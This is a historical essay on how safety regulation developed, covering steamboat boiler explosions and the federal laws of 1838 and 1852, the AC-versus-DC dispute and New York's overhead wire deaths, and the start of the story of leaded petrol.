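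Steamboats stopped constantly for passengers, freight and wood. Engineers kept the boilers hot during stops to avoid the delay of raising steam again. But the main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so while it was stopped, the fire boiled water away and nothing replaced it. Passengers often made this worse by crowding to the landing side, which tilted the boat. Water then ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones and exposed the flues in the higher ones.

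Langlois and colleagues report that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. The Senate Committee reprinted similar figures for British boats, in which 19 of 23 explosions happened while the vessel was stopped or just as its engine started.

The remedy was a feed pump with its own drive, which could supply the boilers while the main engine was stopped, so an owner could save the time without letting the water fall. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the boilers' ills. It came into widespread use only shortly before 1852, more than three decades after the *Washington* exploded. In 1840 the Senate Committee had proposed hand pumps as a backup.

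Speed also attracted customers. The *Moselle* was reputedly the fastest boat on the rivers, and a rival had recently come close to matching it. White, relying on a somewhat sensational steamboat directory of 1856, writes that the *Moselle*'s captain wanted to protect that reputation when he left Cincinnati on 25 April 1838 with an unusually full boat and unusually high steam pressure. All four boilers exploded. White puts the number killed at 81, the Senate Committee at 120, and Langlois and colleagues at 151.

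It is unclear how many explosions racing caused, and Langlois and colleagues call its role debatable. Bored passengers sometimes urged captains to race, so some of the demand for speed came from the people at risk. Engineers also had a safety reason for wanting extra pressure, since a boat that lost headway in a strong current could hit the bank or another vessel.

### Why self-interest was not enough

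Opponents of regulation argued that owners would look after their boilers to protect their property and engineers would do so to protect their lives. The Senate Committee replied that owners usually ran their boats through agents, who might treat the size of the dividend as the best evidence of good management. Insurance reduced the owner's loss "without abating that of the public". Owners also often hired the cheapest engineers available.

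Good engineers were scarce because the trade had grown so fast. Some men served apprenticeships of only three months. Thomas Haldeman, a captain and engineer who investigated explosions, thought hardly one engineer in twenty could calculate the load on a safety valve. Many owners were also short of cash, and a safety device could cost from tens of dollars to $150 or more.

Engineers' own lives were indeed at risk. Inspectors' figures for about 1860, printed in Scientific American, list 34 crew among 80 people killed in explosions. But the Senate Committee thought that engineers had grown used to the danger. Many engineers also didn't understand why explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, though they knew that they did.

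Passengers could have refused to board dangerous boats, but they could not see how much water was in the boiler. The Senate Committee wanted every boat to display its steam pressure and water level where passengers could read them, partly because an engineer would be more careful if others could see him neglecting his work.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham sent two investigators, but owners and officers refused to help them and told them that explosions were none of the government's business. He then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, was starting its own inquiry. The Institute had no money for experiments. Alexander Dallas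 Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay for them. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836 Bache's group tested the popular explanations for boiler explosions one at a time, using a glass boiler 14 inches long and an iron one three feet long, both fitted with thermometers and gauges. They disproved the theory that overheated water in a boiler split into oxygen and hydrogen, and that the hydrogen exploded. They also found that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that injecting more lowered it further, contrary to the theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

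Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, the group slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until they burst, and the explosions were just as destructive. The group found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover. A second team under Walter Johnson built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

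The group also examined a safety device that French law required, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt when the boiler grew too hot. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug unreliable. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube that let heat reach it but shielded it from the pressure.

This work made explosions much less mysterious. If ordinary pressure could burst a weak or overheated boiler, an inspector could look for weak plates and test them. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1840 even the Senate Committee partly blamed explosions on spray flashing into vapour in overheated steam, an explanation Bache's group had disproved four years earlier. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts from the report.

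### The law of 1838

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded. The resulting act, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, was the first federal safety law. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors when an owner or master applied, and the owner paid each inspector $5. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The law did not specify how to inspect them, and it did not require a water-pressure test, which the Senate Committee considered the only practical way to find hidden weaknesses.

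Inspectors earned their fees from the people whose boats they judged. Some issued certificates without going aboard, on the captain's word that everything was in order. The Senate Committee complained that the law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal. The law also required owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but set up no examination to identify them.

Another clause may have made explosions more likely. It required captains to open the safety valve whenever they stopped, to keep the pressure down, or face a $200 fine. The Senate Committee pointed out that opening the valve without pumping in more water emptied the boiler faster and could uncover the flues.

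Congress also tried to deter negligence. Anyone on board whose carelessness killed a passenger faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This should have made it much easier for victims to win, but few sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to contemporary attitudes towards lawsuits and partly to owners who could not be made to pay damages. Limited liability played little part, because most boats belonged to individuals, partnerships or groups of part-owners. Companies owned none of the boats in Hunter's figures for 1840 and only 6.5% in 1860.

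### The law of 1852

A run of disasters between 1847 and 1852 brought Congress back to the subject. The U.S. Congress's amending act of 1852 took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. It made several large changes for passenger boats:

| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' pay | $5 each per inspection, from the owner | Fixed salary of $200 to $2,000 a year, from the Treasury |
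| Boiler test | None specified | Water-pressure test every year |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 lb for a new boiler of standard size, adjusted for others |
| Water supply | Not covered | Enough at all times, moving or not |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful" | Examined and licensed every year |

Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspection, but under the act owners still paid $20 to $35 a year per boat. The money now went to the customs office, so an inspector no longer lost income by failing a boat. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate could go to prison for six months. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones, and boiler makers had to use plates stamped with the iron's maker and quality.

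The standard boiler was 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates. Inspectors tested it at only 165 lb, one and a half times its working limit. The Senate Committee had asked in 1840 for a test at three times the working pressure, the ratio the House of Commons committee had recommended in 1817. Inspectors also enforced the limit loosely. Bernhardt found that boats commonly ran at 175 to 200 lb, above even the test pressure of a standard boiler, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170.

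Some steamboat owners wanted the government to license engineers, although twenty years earlier owners had refused even to talk to its investigators. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing moved some of the cost of training and selecting engineers onto the government and the engineers. It may also have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring poor engineers. Good engineers cost more, and passengers could not easily tell the difference, so each owner had a reason to hire the cheaper man even if all of them would have gained from a safer trade. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the owners' behaviour better than the idea that they opposed any interference.

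Steamboat engineers' associations complained that untrained men were driving down wages and ruining the profession's reputation, and they cared more about licensing than about new safety devices. Some of their leaders later became inspectors.

### Did regulation make the boats safer?

The best-known account is the historian John G. Burke's 1966 article, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". Burke argued that Americans had trusted the enlightened self-interest of owners to protect the public, but that the deaths proved them wrong and, with the help of scientists and engineers, they gradually accepted federal regulation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard paper, similarly credits the two laws together with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths.

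Published death totals for steamboat explosions differ partly because they cover different regions and years. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many deaths to accept as documented. For the whole country, Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848, and Haldeman counted 2,563 from 1818 to 1848. David Denault, an economist who checked newspaper and government reports against directories of vessels, found 2,221 for roughly the same period. He put 79% of those deaths, or about 1,750, on the western rivers. That is close to the total of roughly 1,780 implied by the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues' paper, which cover only those rivers and start in 1825.

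Langlois and colleagues object that total deaths cannot show whether the unregulated system was failing, because traffic was growing so quickly. They divided deaths and explosions by the miles travelled by passengers and crew. Deaths per million person-miles fell from 1.15 in 1830 to 0.084 in 1851 and 0.040 in 1860. For someone travelling 1,000 miles, the chance of dying in an explosion was about 1 in 870 in 1830 and 1 in 25,000 in 1860.

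The first of these figures is misleading on its own because the year of the *Helen McGregor* explosion was by far the worst in the series. In 1829 the rate had been 0.080, slightly lower than in 1851. One large disaster can greatly change a year's death rate, so the number of explosions is a steadier measure.

To separate the effect of the laws from gradual improvement, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression on the 36 years from 1825 to 1860. It related the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles to time, the boats' average age and crowding, and whether the year came after the 1852 law. The coefficient on time was −0.176, meaning that the explosion rate fell by about 16% a year, other things equal. A similar term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant. The coefficient for the 1852 law was −1.049, a drop of about 65% on top of the trend.

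In tests of other years, a break in 1848 or 1850 had no significant effect, and one in 1854 or 1856 had a weaker effect than one in 1852. This supports the law as the cause, since new equipment that spread slowly would be unlikely to produce such a sharp change. The trend from before the law projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual figure was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022. If the projection is right, the boats would eventually have become nearly as safe without the law, but many people would have died in the meantime.

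The 16% figure needs care. Explosions per person-mile actually fell by about 6.5% a year between the late 1820s and about 1850. The regression gives a larger number because it attributes many explosions to crowding, which was increasing, and asks what would have happened without it. Crowding also affects the measure itself. A boat that carries twice as many people produces twice as many person-miles, so its explosion rate per person-mile halves even if its boilers are no better. Dividing the same explosions by the tonnage of the fleet avoids this:

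| Years | Explosions | Per million person-miles | Per 10,000 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | 95 | 0.026 | 1.9 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 0.002 | 0.3 |

The rate per ton barely changed within the first two periods. It halved at about the time of the first law and fell by more than two-thirds after the second. The improvement looks less steady than Langlois and colleagues suggest. However, boats became faster and ran for more days each year, so a constant rate per ton means the risk per mile was falling. The first drop is hard to credit to the first law, because inspectors sometimes never boarded the boats. The western engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, according to Hunter, and that may explain much of the drop.

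The study is also a first draft, with only eight years of data after the 1852 law and no comparison group of similar boats that the law did not cover. Glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler ends and the doctor pump all came into use shortly before 1852, so they may account for some of the law's apparent effect. Nobody can fully separate the pump's effect from the law's, because the law required what the pump did. The tables contain errors, such as traffic figures for 1830 that repeat those for 1828. Bernhardt reads Denault's earlier thesis as showing that inspection had no demonstrable effect on deaths and injuries, which is hard to reconcile with the joint paper.

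Langlois and colleagues have a good case that travel was becoming safer per mile before effective regulation, and that Burke was wrong if he meant that the danger was out of control. They compare the boiler risk to that of driving for much of the twentieth century, though their steamboat figures leave out snags and fires. But gradual improvement does not show that self-interest was enough, because some of the knowledge behind it came from government-funded research. Langlois and colleagues themselves suggest that this research may have mattered more than the inspections, but they did not test that idea, and the research report's small circulation before 1849 counts against it.

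Burke's argument is strongest for the 1852 law, where his critics' own regression supports it. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 190 people a year in the four years before the law took effect and about 70 a year in the eight years after, even though people were travelling 50% more miles.

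## Electrification and the dispute over alternating current, 1879–1900

American cities got electric light in two forms. Arc lamps, which made a harsh white light between two carbon rods, suited streets and large shops. The Brush Electric Company lit part of Broadway with them in 1880, and each one replaced four or five gas lamps, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. Incandescent lamps, which glow from a thin filament in a glass bulb, were mild enough for a room. Thomas Edison developed a practical one in 1879, and in September 1882 he opened a power station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan. The station supplied direct current (DC), which flows one way, at about 110 volts through buried cables. In 1886 George Westinghouse, a manufacturer of railway brakes, began selling a rival system that used alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second,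 and carried it through the streets at 1,000 volts.

### Why high voltage was cheaper and more dangerous

The power an electric line carries is its voltage multiplied by its current. Some of that power is lost as heat in the wire, and the loss equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Sending 100 kW at 100 volts takes 1,000 amperes, so a line with a resistance of 0.01 ohm loses 1,000² × 0.01 watts, or 10 kW. At 1,000 volts, sending 100 kW takes 100 amperes, and the loss is 100² × 0.01 watts, or 0.1 kW.

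A company could instead use this benefit to save copper. Princeton Info's *The Papers of Thomas Edison* quotes the editors of Edison's papers, who call the amount of copper "the great problem" of a lighting system. If a company accepted losing a tenth of its power, the 1,000-volt line could have a hundred times the resistance, so its wires would need only a hundredth of the cross-section. Or the company could use the original weight of copper to make a line ten times as long. A station that reaches ten times as far can in principle find customers in a hundred times the area, though it needs more copper to serve them all.

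According to American Heritage, Edison's current could travel only about a mile, so a large city needed many small stations on expensive central land. In 1883 Edison reduced the copper needed with a three-wire system that put 220 volts between the outer wires and 110 between each outer wire and the middle one. Doubling the voltage let each wire have a quarter of the cross-sectional area, so the three wires together used 37.5% as much copper as a two-wire system. But a 1,000-volt line could carry the same power the same distance, with the same percentage loss, using about a thirtieth of the copper in the three-wire system.

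Westinghouse's system carried current through the streets at 1,000 volts, which was too high for use in homes, so it used transformers to lower the voltage. A transformer consists of two coils of wire around an iron core. An alternating current in one coil produces an alternating current in the other, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. With twenty turns on the street side for every one on the house side, 1,000 volts becomes 50. A steady direct current in one coil produces no current in the other, so Edison's stations had to generate power at roughly the voltage their customers used.

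The voltage that drives current along a wire also drives it through anyone who touches the wire while in contact with the ground. Ten times the voltage pushes at least ten times the current through the body. Current also leaks more easily through damp or cracked insulation at higher voltage.

Companies had put high-voltage wires in the streets before Westinghouse did, because they ran arc lamps in series on a single long circuit. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (*North American Review*, November 1889), Edison calculated that the usual circuit of forty lamps, at 50 volts each, required 2,000 volts. Dividing the lamps among four circuits would have reduced the voltage to 500 on each, but required two and a half times as much copper. The choice, he wrote, was "simply of investment". Most arc-light machines produced a pulsing direct current, so a high-voltage wire could kill even if it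 carried no AC.

### Capital, patents and customers

Edison had the support of Wall Street. According to correspondence in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, J. P. Morgan's bank, Drexel, Morgan & Company, handled financial transactions for Edison and his companies. Local companies bought the right to use his system and raised their own capital. Westinghouse tried to frighten their investors away. Edward Johnson wrote to Edison on 9 December 1887 that Westinghouse had convinced the Philadelphia backers they were buying a system Edison's company did not own, and that they wanted to stop and wait. The Boston backers were less worried and increased their company's capital by $175,000, to $675,000.

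Westinghouse's system combined other people's inventions. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) traces the transformer to Lucien Gaulard and John Gibbs, the method of connecting transformers to the Hungarian firm Ganz, and the system's first generators to Siemens and Halske in Germany. Westinghouse saw that these inventions could form a complete commercial system, and he supplied the money. William Stanley, who made the early experiments work, later said the terms of that funding were unfavourable to him. The system's first commercial station began operating in Buffalo on 30 November 1886.

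Customers took to alternating current quickly. In a December 1888 letter to the New York Post, printed as a paid advertisement, Westinghouse compared his company's orders for central stations with Edison's. Edison's company had sold equipment for 44,000 lamps in a year, while Westinghouse's had taken orders for 48,000 in October alone. He presumably chose a good month, and more than half of those lamps were for London. Even without the London lamps, the month's orders were about six times Edison's monthly average. Westinghouse credited high voltage, which he said brought the price of incandescent light "within the reach of the multitude".

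Edison hoped to profit from his rivals' sales through his lamp patent. In an 1888 letter to Edward Johnson, he argued against settling with Thomson-Houston, another competitor, because if he won in court "we will get paid for all the plants they sell". He won, but the courts did not finally uphold the patent until 1892, and it expired in 1894. His technical answer to AC was a more efficient lamp. A lamp that needed half the power could be supplied through thinner wires, which he expected would make it impossible for AC companies to compete.

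Thomson-Houston at first stayed out of AC on safety grounds. If the insulation between a transformer's two coils failed, the street voltage could enter the house. Elihu Thomson, the company's chief inventor, advised against selling AC until he found a device to protect against this. The company entered the market in 1887, a year or so behind Westinghouse. The delay shows that a company could wait for a safety device and still compete, at least when the wait was short.

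### Deaths and injunctions in New York

By the mid-1880s New York's lighting wires ran among hundreds of telegraph and telephone wires that linemen were used to handling. In 1884 the state legislature ordered all these wires to be put underground by 1 November 1885. This was impossible because nobody had built the conduits. A second law in 1885 created a commission to plan the conduits, and a third in 1887 gave the commission's powers to a Board of Electrical Control that included the mayor. Van Brunt sets out this history in an 1889 appeal ruling, *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*.

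The companies resisted at every stage. In March 1888 a blizzard brought down poles across the city and left live wires in the streets. According to the City University of New York, the Brush company threatened in the following months to leave the city if it had to bury its wires. Western Union, the telegraph monopoly, challenged the law in federal court, which upheld it in April 1889 (*Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York et al.*).

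Counts of the people killed by the wires differ. The fullest surviving list comes from Harold Brown, an engineer campaigning against AC. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, he put national deaths from all electric lighting at 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He had collected reports from newspapers and correspondents, and thought he had found little more than half of the deaths. For New York, he listed six people killed in under five weeks that autumn: a lighting company's superintendent, a fruit dealer and four linemen. Historians at the Thomas A. Edison Papers give a more cautious count of at least five in the last four months of the year.

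The sixth death on Brown's list turned the public against the companies. On 11 October John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, touched a live wire above a busy street near City Hall. His body hung there burning for more than an hour while thousands of people watched. His death was a clear case of external harm, because the current that killed him came from a lighting company he did not work for.

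The city had already begun to act. On 9 October, the day after another lineman died, the Board told the companies to stop using their overhead lighting wires until its expert had certified them as safe. On 12 October Mayor Hugh Grant ordered all the badly insulated ones removed. Two nights later more than a thousand lights were out. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) calls this the nation's first blackout.

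The lighting companies got an injunction. Judge Andrews agreed that an uninsulated wire was a public nuisance and that the Board could order a company to stop using it. But he required the city to specify each defect in writing and allow a reasonable time for repairs before taking anything down. The companies' argument had some substance, because the city had not built enough conduits for their wires and would not let them build their own. The companies said the Board had also refused them permits to make repairs.

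Van Brunt and his colleagues reversed the order before the end of the year. They found that the companies had settled the quarrel over repair permits in August, two months before the worst accidents. Even before August, the companies could have asked a court to compel the Board to issue the permits, but they had not tried. Van Brunt had no doubt that they would have found a way if their revenue had depended on it. Instead, they had used the dispute as an excuse to avoid "the expenditures of money necessary to render their apparatus safe". He called this gross negligence. His colleague Barrett added that requiring notice before the city removed a deadly wire would "set a premium upon corporate negligence".

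That finding is unusually direct evidence that firms knew about a danger and saved money by not fixing it. Their own lawyers conceded that a wire with bad insulation was a nuisance. Repairs cost money immediately, but an accident might happen on another company's pole and kill another company's employee, so it was uncertain who would pay.

Once the injunction was lifted, city workers cut down miles of wire. According to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, the Brush company dismissed about 500 men and the city prepared to return to gas lighting. The return was brief, and over the next few years the companies moved thousands of wires underground and took down the poles.

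### What the rivals claimed

Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, points out that New Yorkers both wanted electric light and feared it. That made safety a good selling point, and an early pamphlet from the Edison Electric Light Company had already reprinted accounts of gruesome deaths from high-voltage AC. Three days after Feeks died, the *North American Review* asked Edison for an article on how to avoid the danger, and Bryce urged him by telegram to be quick, before the public forgot.

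Edison's article proposed limiting DC to 600 or 700 volts. He could not name a safe voltage for AC, and wrote that he personally wanted "to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents". His New York network never exceeded 220 volts, so the rules would have cost it nothing, but they would have forced the arc-light companies to rebuild their systems and put Westinghouse out of business. Like Boulton and Watt when they warned against high-pressure steam, Edison was describing a real danger in a rival product that was taking his customers.

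Edison was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at the same voltage. AC makes the muscles clench, so a person who grasps a wire may be unable to let go, and it more easily disturbs the heart. He cited experiments on animals by the French physiologist Arsène d'Arsonval, in which AC killed above 120 volts, while a 420-volt battery killed only if the experimenter repeatedly interrupted its current.

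But the two currents reached customers at different voltages. D'Arsonval's figures suggest that AC is about three and a half times as dangerous as DC, volt for volt. By that ratio, the 50 volts AC in a Westinghouse customer's house was equivalent to about 175 volts DC, which is within the range of 110 to 220 volts that Edison's customers had. This comparison is crude and based on a few animals, but it gives no reason to think that one kind of house was much safer than the other. The danger differed mainly in the street, where Westinghouse's mains carried 1,000 volts, often overhead, and Edison's low-voltage mains lay underground.

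Edison opposed the most obvious remedy, burying the high-voltage wires as well. He predicted that no insulation would last in the damp, and that the current would spread through telephone and low-voltage wires into houses and offices. He cited an accident at the corner of William and Wall Streets, where two of his own company's buried conductors had touched and a current at only 110 volts had melted several feet of iron pipe and the paving stones above it. He meant to suggest how much worse 2,000 volts would be, but the accident also showed that the low-voltage current he called harmless could start a serious fire. He was right that insulation deteriorates, but the city buried the wires anyway, and the many indoor deaths he had predicted did not follow.

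Edison seems to have believed most of what he said. In 1882, years before Westinghouse entered the business, an animal welfare advocate asked him how to kill large animals painlessly, and he recommended an AC generator. He also wrote that he had protested when his company bought the American rights to a European AC system, and that it would never sell one with his consent. Yet in Edison's letter to the Edison General Electric Co of 30 October 1889, just as the article was appearing, he told the company it needed an AC system that would "follow as closely as possible the model of the Westinghouse system". He may only have wanted something to offer customers who insisted on AC. Either way, a shrinking market led him to abandon in private the absolute opposition he expressed in public. The next day he was looking for weaknesses in the legal rights of the overhead companies, and on 6 November,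 in Edison's letter to Jacob Hobart Herrick, he took up the idea of using the *Evening Post* against them.

Westinghouse's claims were at least as misleading. In his 1888 letter, he stated that people of ordinary health could withstand more than 1,000 volts without permanent harm, citing a workman who had held a live wire for three minutes and gone back to work. He also claimed that AC was less dangerous than DC because its reversals prevented chemical damage to the body, and that the street current could never enter a house "by any possibility", although that danger was the reason Thomson had held back from AC. By the following spring, according to Brown's letter to Westinghouse, one of Westinghouse's own electricians had publicly admitted knowing of at least three deaths. Westinghouse's criticism of the animal experiments was better founded. The experimenters had used large, wet electrodes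 and sent the current straight through the brain and spine, which an accidental touch of the hand would rarely do.

The two sides also disagreed about the death toll. By 1890 Brown publicly attributed 30 deaths to AC, fewer than the 40 in his letter to Edison of 7 November 1889. Westinghouse's investigators accepted one as possible. Brown's October list contains 18 named or described cases. By his own labels, AC caused ten of them, pulsing or arc-light circuits caused seven, and one could have been either. Only one entry names Westinghouse equipment, although some of the others may have involved it. Even this partisan list shows that high voltage and poor insulation were killing people on both kinds of circuit.

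Gas companies also warned about electrical accidents and recommended gas as the safe choice. They had street-lighting contracts to protect, and in 1885 seven of the nine bidders to light New York were gas companies. But gas suffocated people in their sleep and set fire to buildings. It probably killed more people than electricity did in these years, although it also lit far more rooms.

### Harold Brown and the electric chair

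Brown came to public attention in June 1888 with a letter to the *Evening Post* calling for restrictions on AC. He was largely self-taught and had worked for the Brush company. His critics pointed out that he had patented ways to run indoor lamps from high-voltage arc circuits. Edison let Brown use his laboratory and told his assistant Arthur Kennelly to help. On 30 July 1888, before an audience at Columbia College, Brown gave a dog a series of DC shocks, which it survived, and then killed it with AC at about 300 volts. The comparison was flawed because the DC shocks had already injured the dog.

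New York State was meanwhile looking for a replacement for hanging. Alfred Southwick, a Buffalo dentist on the state's commission, had proposed electricity and wanted Edison's reputation behind it. Edison wrote to him on 19 December 1887 that he would gladly help to abolish capital punishment. But if the state was going to execute people, he recommended "alternating machines", made principally by "Mr. Geo. Westinghouse, Pittsburgh". The legislature adopted electrocution in 1888 without specifying the current. That December, Brown and Kennelly killed larger animals at Edison's laboratory for a committee of the Medico-Legal Society, which then recommended AC.

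Edison's company made good use of the result. Frank Hastings, the company's secretary and treasurer, wrote to Edison that by January 1889 Brown's circular on the dangers of AC had gone to mayors, city officials, insurance men and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. The circular called AC the "executioner's current". Brown told Edison in a letter of 17 March 1889 that he had also visited Scranton, Pennsylvania, as an expert for the city and pressed it to ban AC above 200 volts.

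The state commissioned Brown to buy the generators for its executions, and he told Edison in a letter of 27 March 1889 that he needed $7,000 to $8,000. Westinghouse would not knowingly have sold him any generators. Thomson-Houston helped him obtain Westinghouse machines. It had been selling AC itself since 1887, so it can hardly have thought the current too dangerous to use. Hughes suggests that Thomson-Houston shared Edison's interest in weakening Westinghouse, and was a useful partner because nobody associated it with the campaign.

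In December 1888 Brown publicly denied ever having worked for Edison. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters stolen from his files, including correspondence with both companies. Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief, which largely confirmed that the letters were genuine. The state still kept him on. On 6 August 1890 it used the Westinghouse generators to execute William Kemmler, a convicted murderer, and needed two shocks to kill him.

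The campaign failed to get AC banned. In February 1890, Edison spoke for a bill to limit voltages before a committee of the Virginia legislature. Opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia cities and towns with electricity used his system, so the bill would have shut down most of the state's lighting. Customers elsewhere kept buying AC.

Popular accounts exaggerate Edison's part. He did not invent the electric chair. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, his company's officers, not Edison, helped to get the Westinghouse machine for Kemmler's execution. By 1888 he was mainly a consultant to the lighting companies and spent most of his time on other inventions. Nor did he electrocute Topsy, a circus elephant killed at Coney Island in January 1903. *Did Edison really electrocute Topsy the Elephant?*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers, finds no mention of him in the newspaper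 reports or of the elephant in his letters. The dispute over AC had ended a decade earlier, and he had left the lighting business. A film company bearing his name filmed the event. Experiments on dogs did take place at his laboratory, but they began with an enquiry from the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which wanted a humane way to kill strays. Edison knew about the experiments and defended them, writing in 1889 that he had taken animal life in the belief that "the end justified the means".

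### Fire insurance and the wiring code

Low-voltage systems could still start fires. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current. A wire too thin for its load could scorch the wood behind a wall, and a loose joint could spark. Most of the people killed by shock were linemen, but fire threatened every customer, and fire insurers paid for the damage.

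The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued rules for electric wiring in 1881, before Pearl Street opened. Insurers charged less for buildings that followed the rules. Suppose a mill insured for $200,000 paid a premium of 1%, or $2,000 a year, and its insurer cut the premium by a tenth for approved wiring. The owner would save $200 a year, so $600 of thicker wire, better insulation and fuses would pay for itself in three years, even if the owner was not worried about fire.

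The method suited fire better than it had suited boilers. A fire policy covered the building itself, so unlike the Manchester boiler association, the insurer bore most of the loss and had good reason to price the risk from wiring correctly. The insurer could also see how careful the customer was, because wiring was fairly easy to inspect before the walls were plastered.

However, an inspector could not tell by looking whether a switch or socket would overheat after a year of use. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, set up a laboratory in 1894 to test equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and in 1898 it published a list of approved devices. Manufacturers also faced conflicting rules from different bodies, so a fitting that passed in one city could fail in the next. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies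 met in 1896 to agree on a single set of rules. They published it in 1897 as the National Electrical Code, which gave manufacturers a national market for any device that met it.

The insurers' rules did little to prevent more deaths in the streets, because a lineman's death cost a fire insurer nothing and insurers had no power over wires strung between poles. In New York, the mayor, the courts and a crew with wire cutters had to deal with those wires.

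### Who profited and whether competition helped

Westinghouse won the argument over AC, but he almost lost his company when it ran short of cash in the financial panic of late 1890. He had to reorganise it the following year with new backers. In 1892 Edison General Electric merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, and Edison left the lighting business. His investors did well because the new company became hugely profitable selling AC, which he had wanted to prohibit.

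The overhead arc-light companies lost wires, poles and months of revenue. The gas companies, which had warned about electricity, fared better than they may have expected. New York's Consolidated Gas Company merged with the local Edison company in 1900 and later absorbed several smaller electric companies. As with Cornish steam, much of the gain went to users, who got cheaper light. Because AC had become much cheaper to supply over distance, it made up more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States by 1917.

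Competition for customers made the streets more dangerous. Edison complained that new companies put up cheap stations on the outskirts and ran thin wires over long distances because they could not afford to consider "the security of the public". He was not a neutral witness, but the court's findings about neglected insulation support his complaint. A company that paid to bury its wires or keep them in good repair had to recover the cost while competing with rivals that had not spent the money. Edison's own company showed that burial was possible by burying its cables from the start, but low voltage made the work easier, and the company would have found it hard to sell its system as the safe one without buried cables.

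Rivalry between the two systems usefully drew attention to the dangers of electricity. Steamboat owners had no interest in warning passengers about boilers, but some electric companies were willing to pay for animal experiments, lists of the dead and a mailing to every sizeable town to publicise the dangers of a competitor's system. Without them, the public might have heard mostly from the trade's own association, which resolved unanimously in 1888 that neither current was dangerous. But the publicity concentrated on the kind of current, because that distinguished the sellers. Insulating and burying the wires mattered more to anyone walking under them, but the campaigners had much less to gain from promoting those measures.

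## Leaded petrol and slow, hidden harm, 1921–2021

Lead from car exhausts harmed people over years, and few of them ever knew it, whereas boilers and live wires killed people at once, in places where an inquest could look for the cause. The lead came from tetraethyl lead, a compound that researchers at General Motors (GM) first tried in petrol on 9 December 1921. By 1939 refiners were adding it to about 70% of American petrol, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

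### How lead stopped engine knock

In a petrol engine, the piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. The burning gas heats and compresses the unburned mixture. If the unburned mixture gets hot enough, it ignites all at once, which makes a metallic knock and can damage the engine.

Compressing the mixture more makes knock more likely, but it also gets more work out of the fuel. In an idealised engine that compresses the mixture to 1/c of its volume, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes work is 1 − 1/c^0.4. That share is 43% at a compression ratio of 4:1, roughly that of Ford's Model T, and 54% at 7:1, which means about a quarter more work from each gallon. Real engines convert much less of the fuel's energy, but they also gain from higher compression.

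Tetraethyl lead breaks up in the heat of the cylinder and forms lead oxide, which interrupts the chain reactions that would set off the unburnt mixture. Much of the lead then left through the exhaust pipe. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), a gallon of petrol needed only 2 to 4 grams of the additive, which cost about a penny. GM sold it as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

### The alternatives and the patents

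Thomas Midgley, a mechanical engineer who worked for GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, made the discovery. They already knew of other remedies. Some, like ethanol and benzene, had to make up a tenth to a half of the fuel, while others worked in tiny doses. The historian Bill Kovarik reconstructed this work from GM files that opened in 1991. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994), he reports that Midgley applied for a patent on an alcohol blend in 1920. Two months before the lead discovery, Midgley drove a car with a 7:1 compression ratio from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol with 30% alcohol, and told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages".

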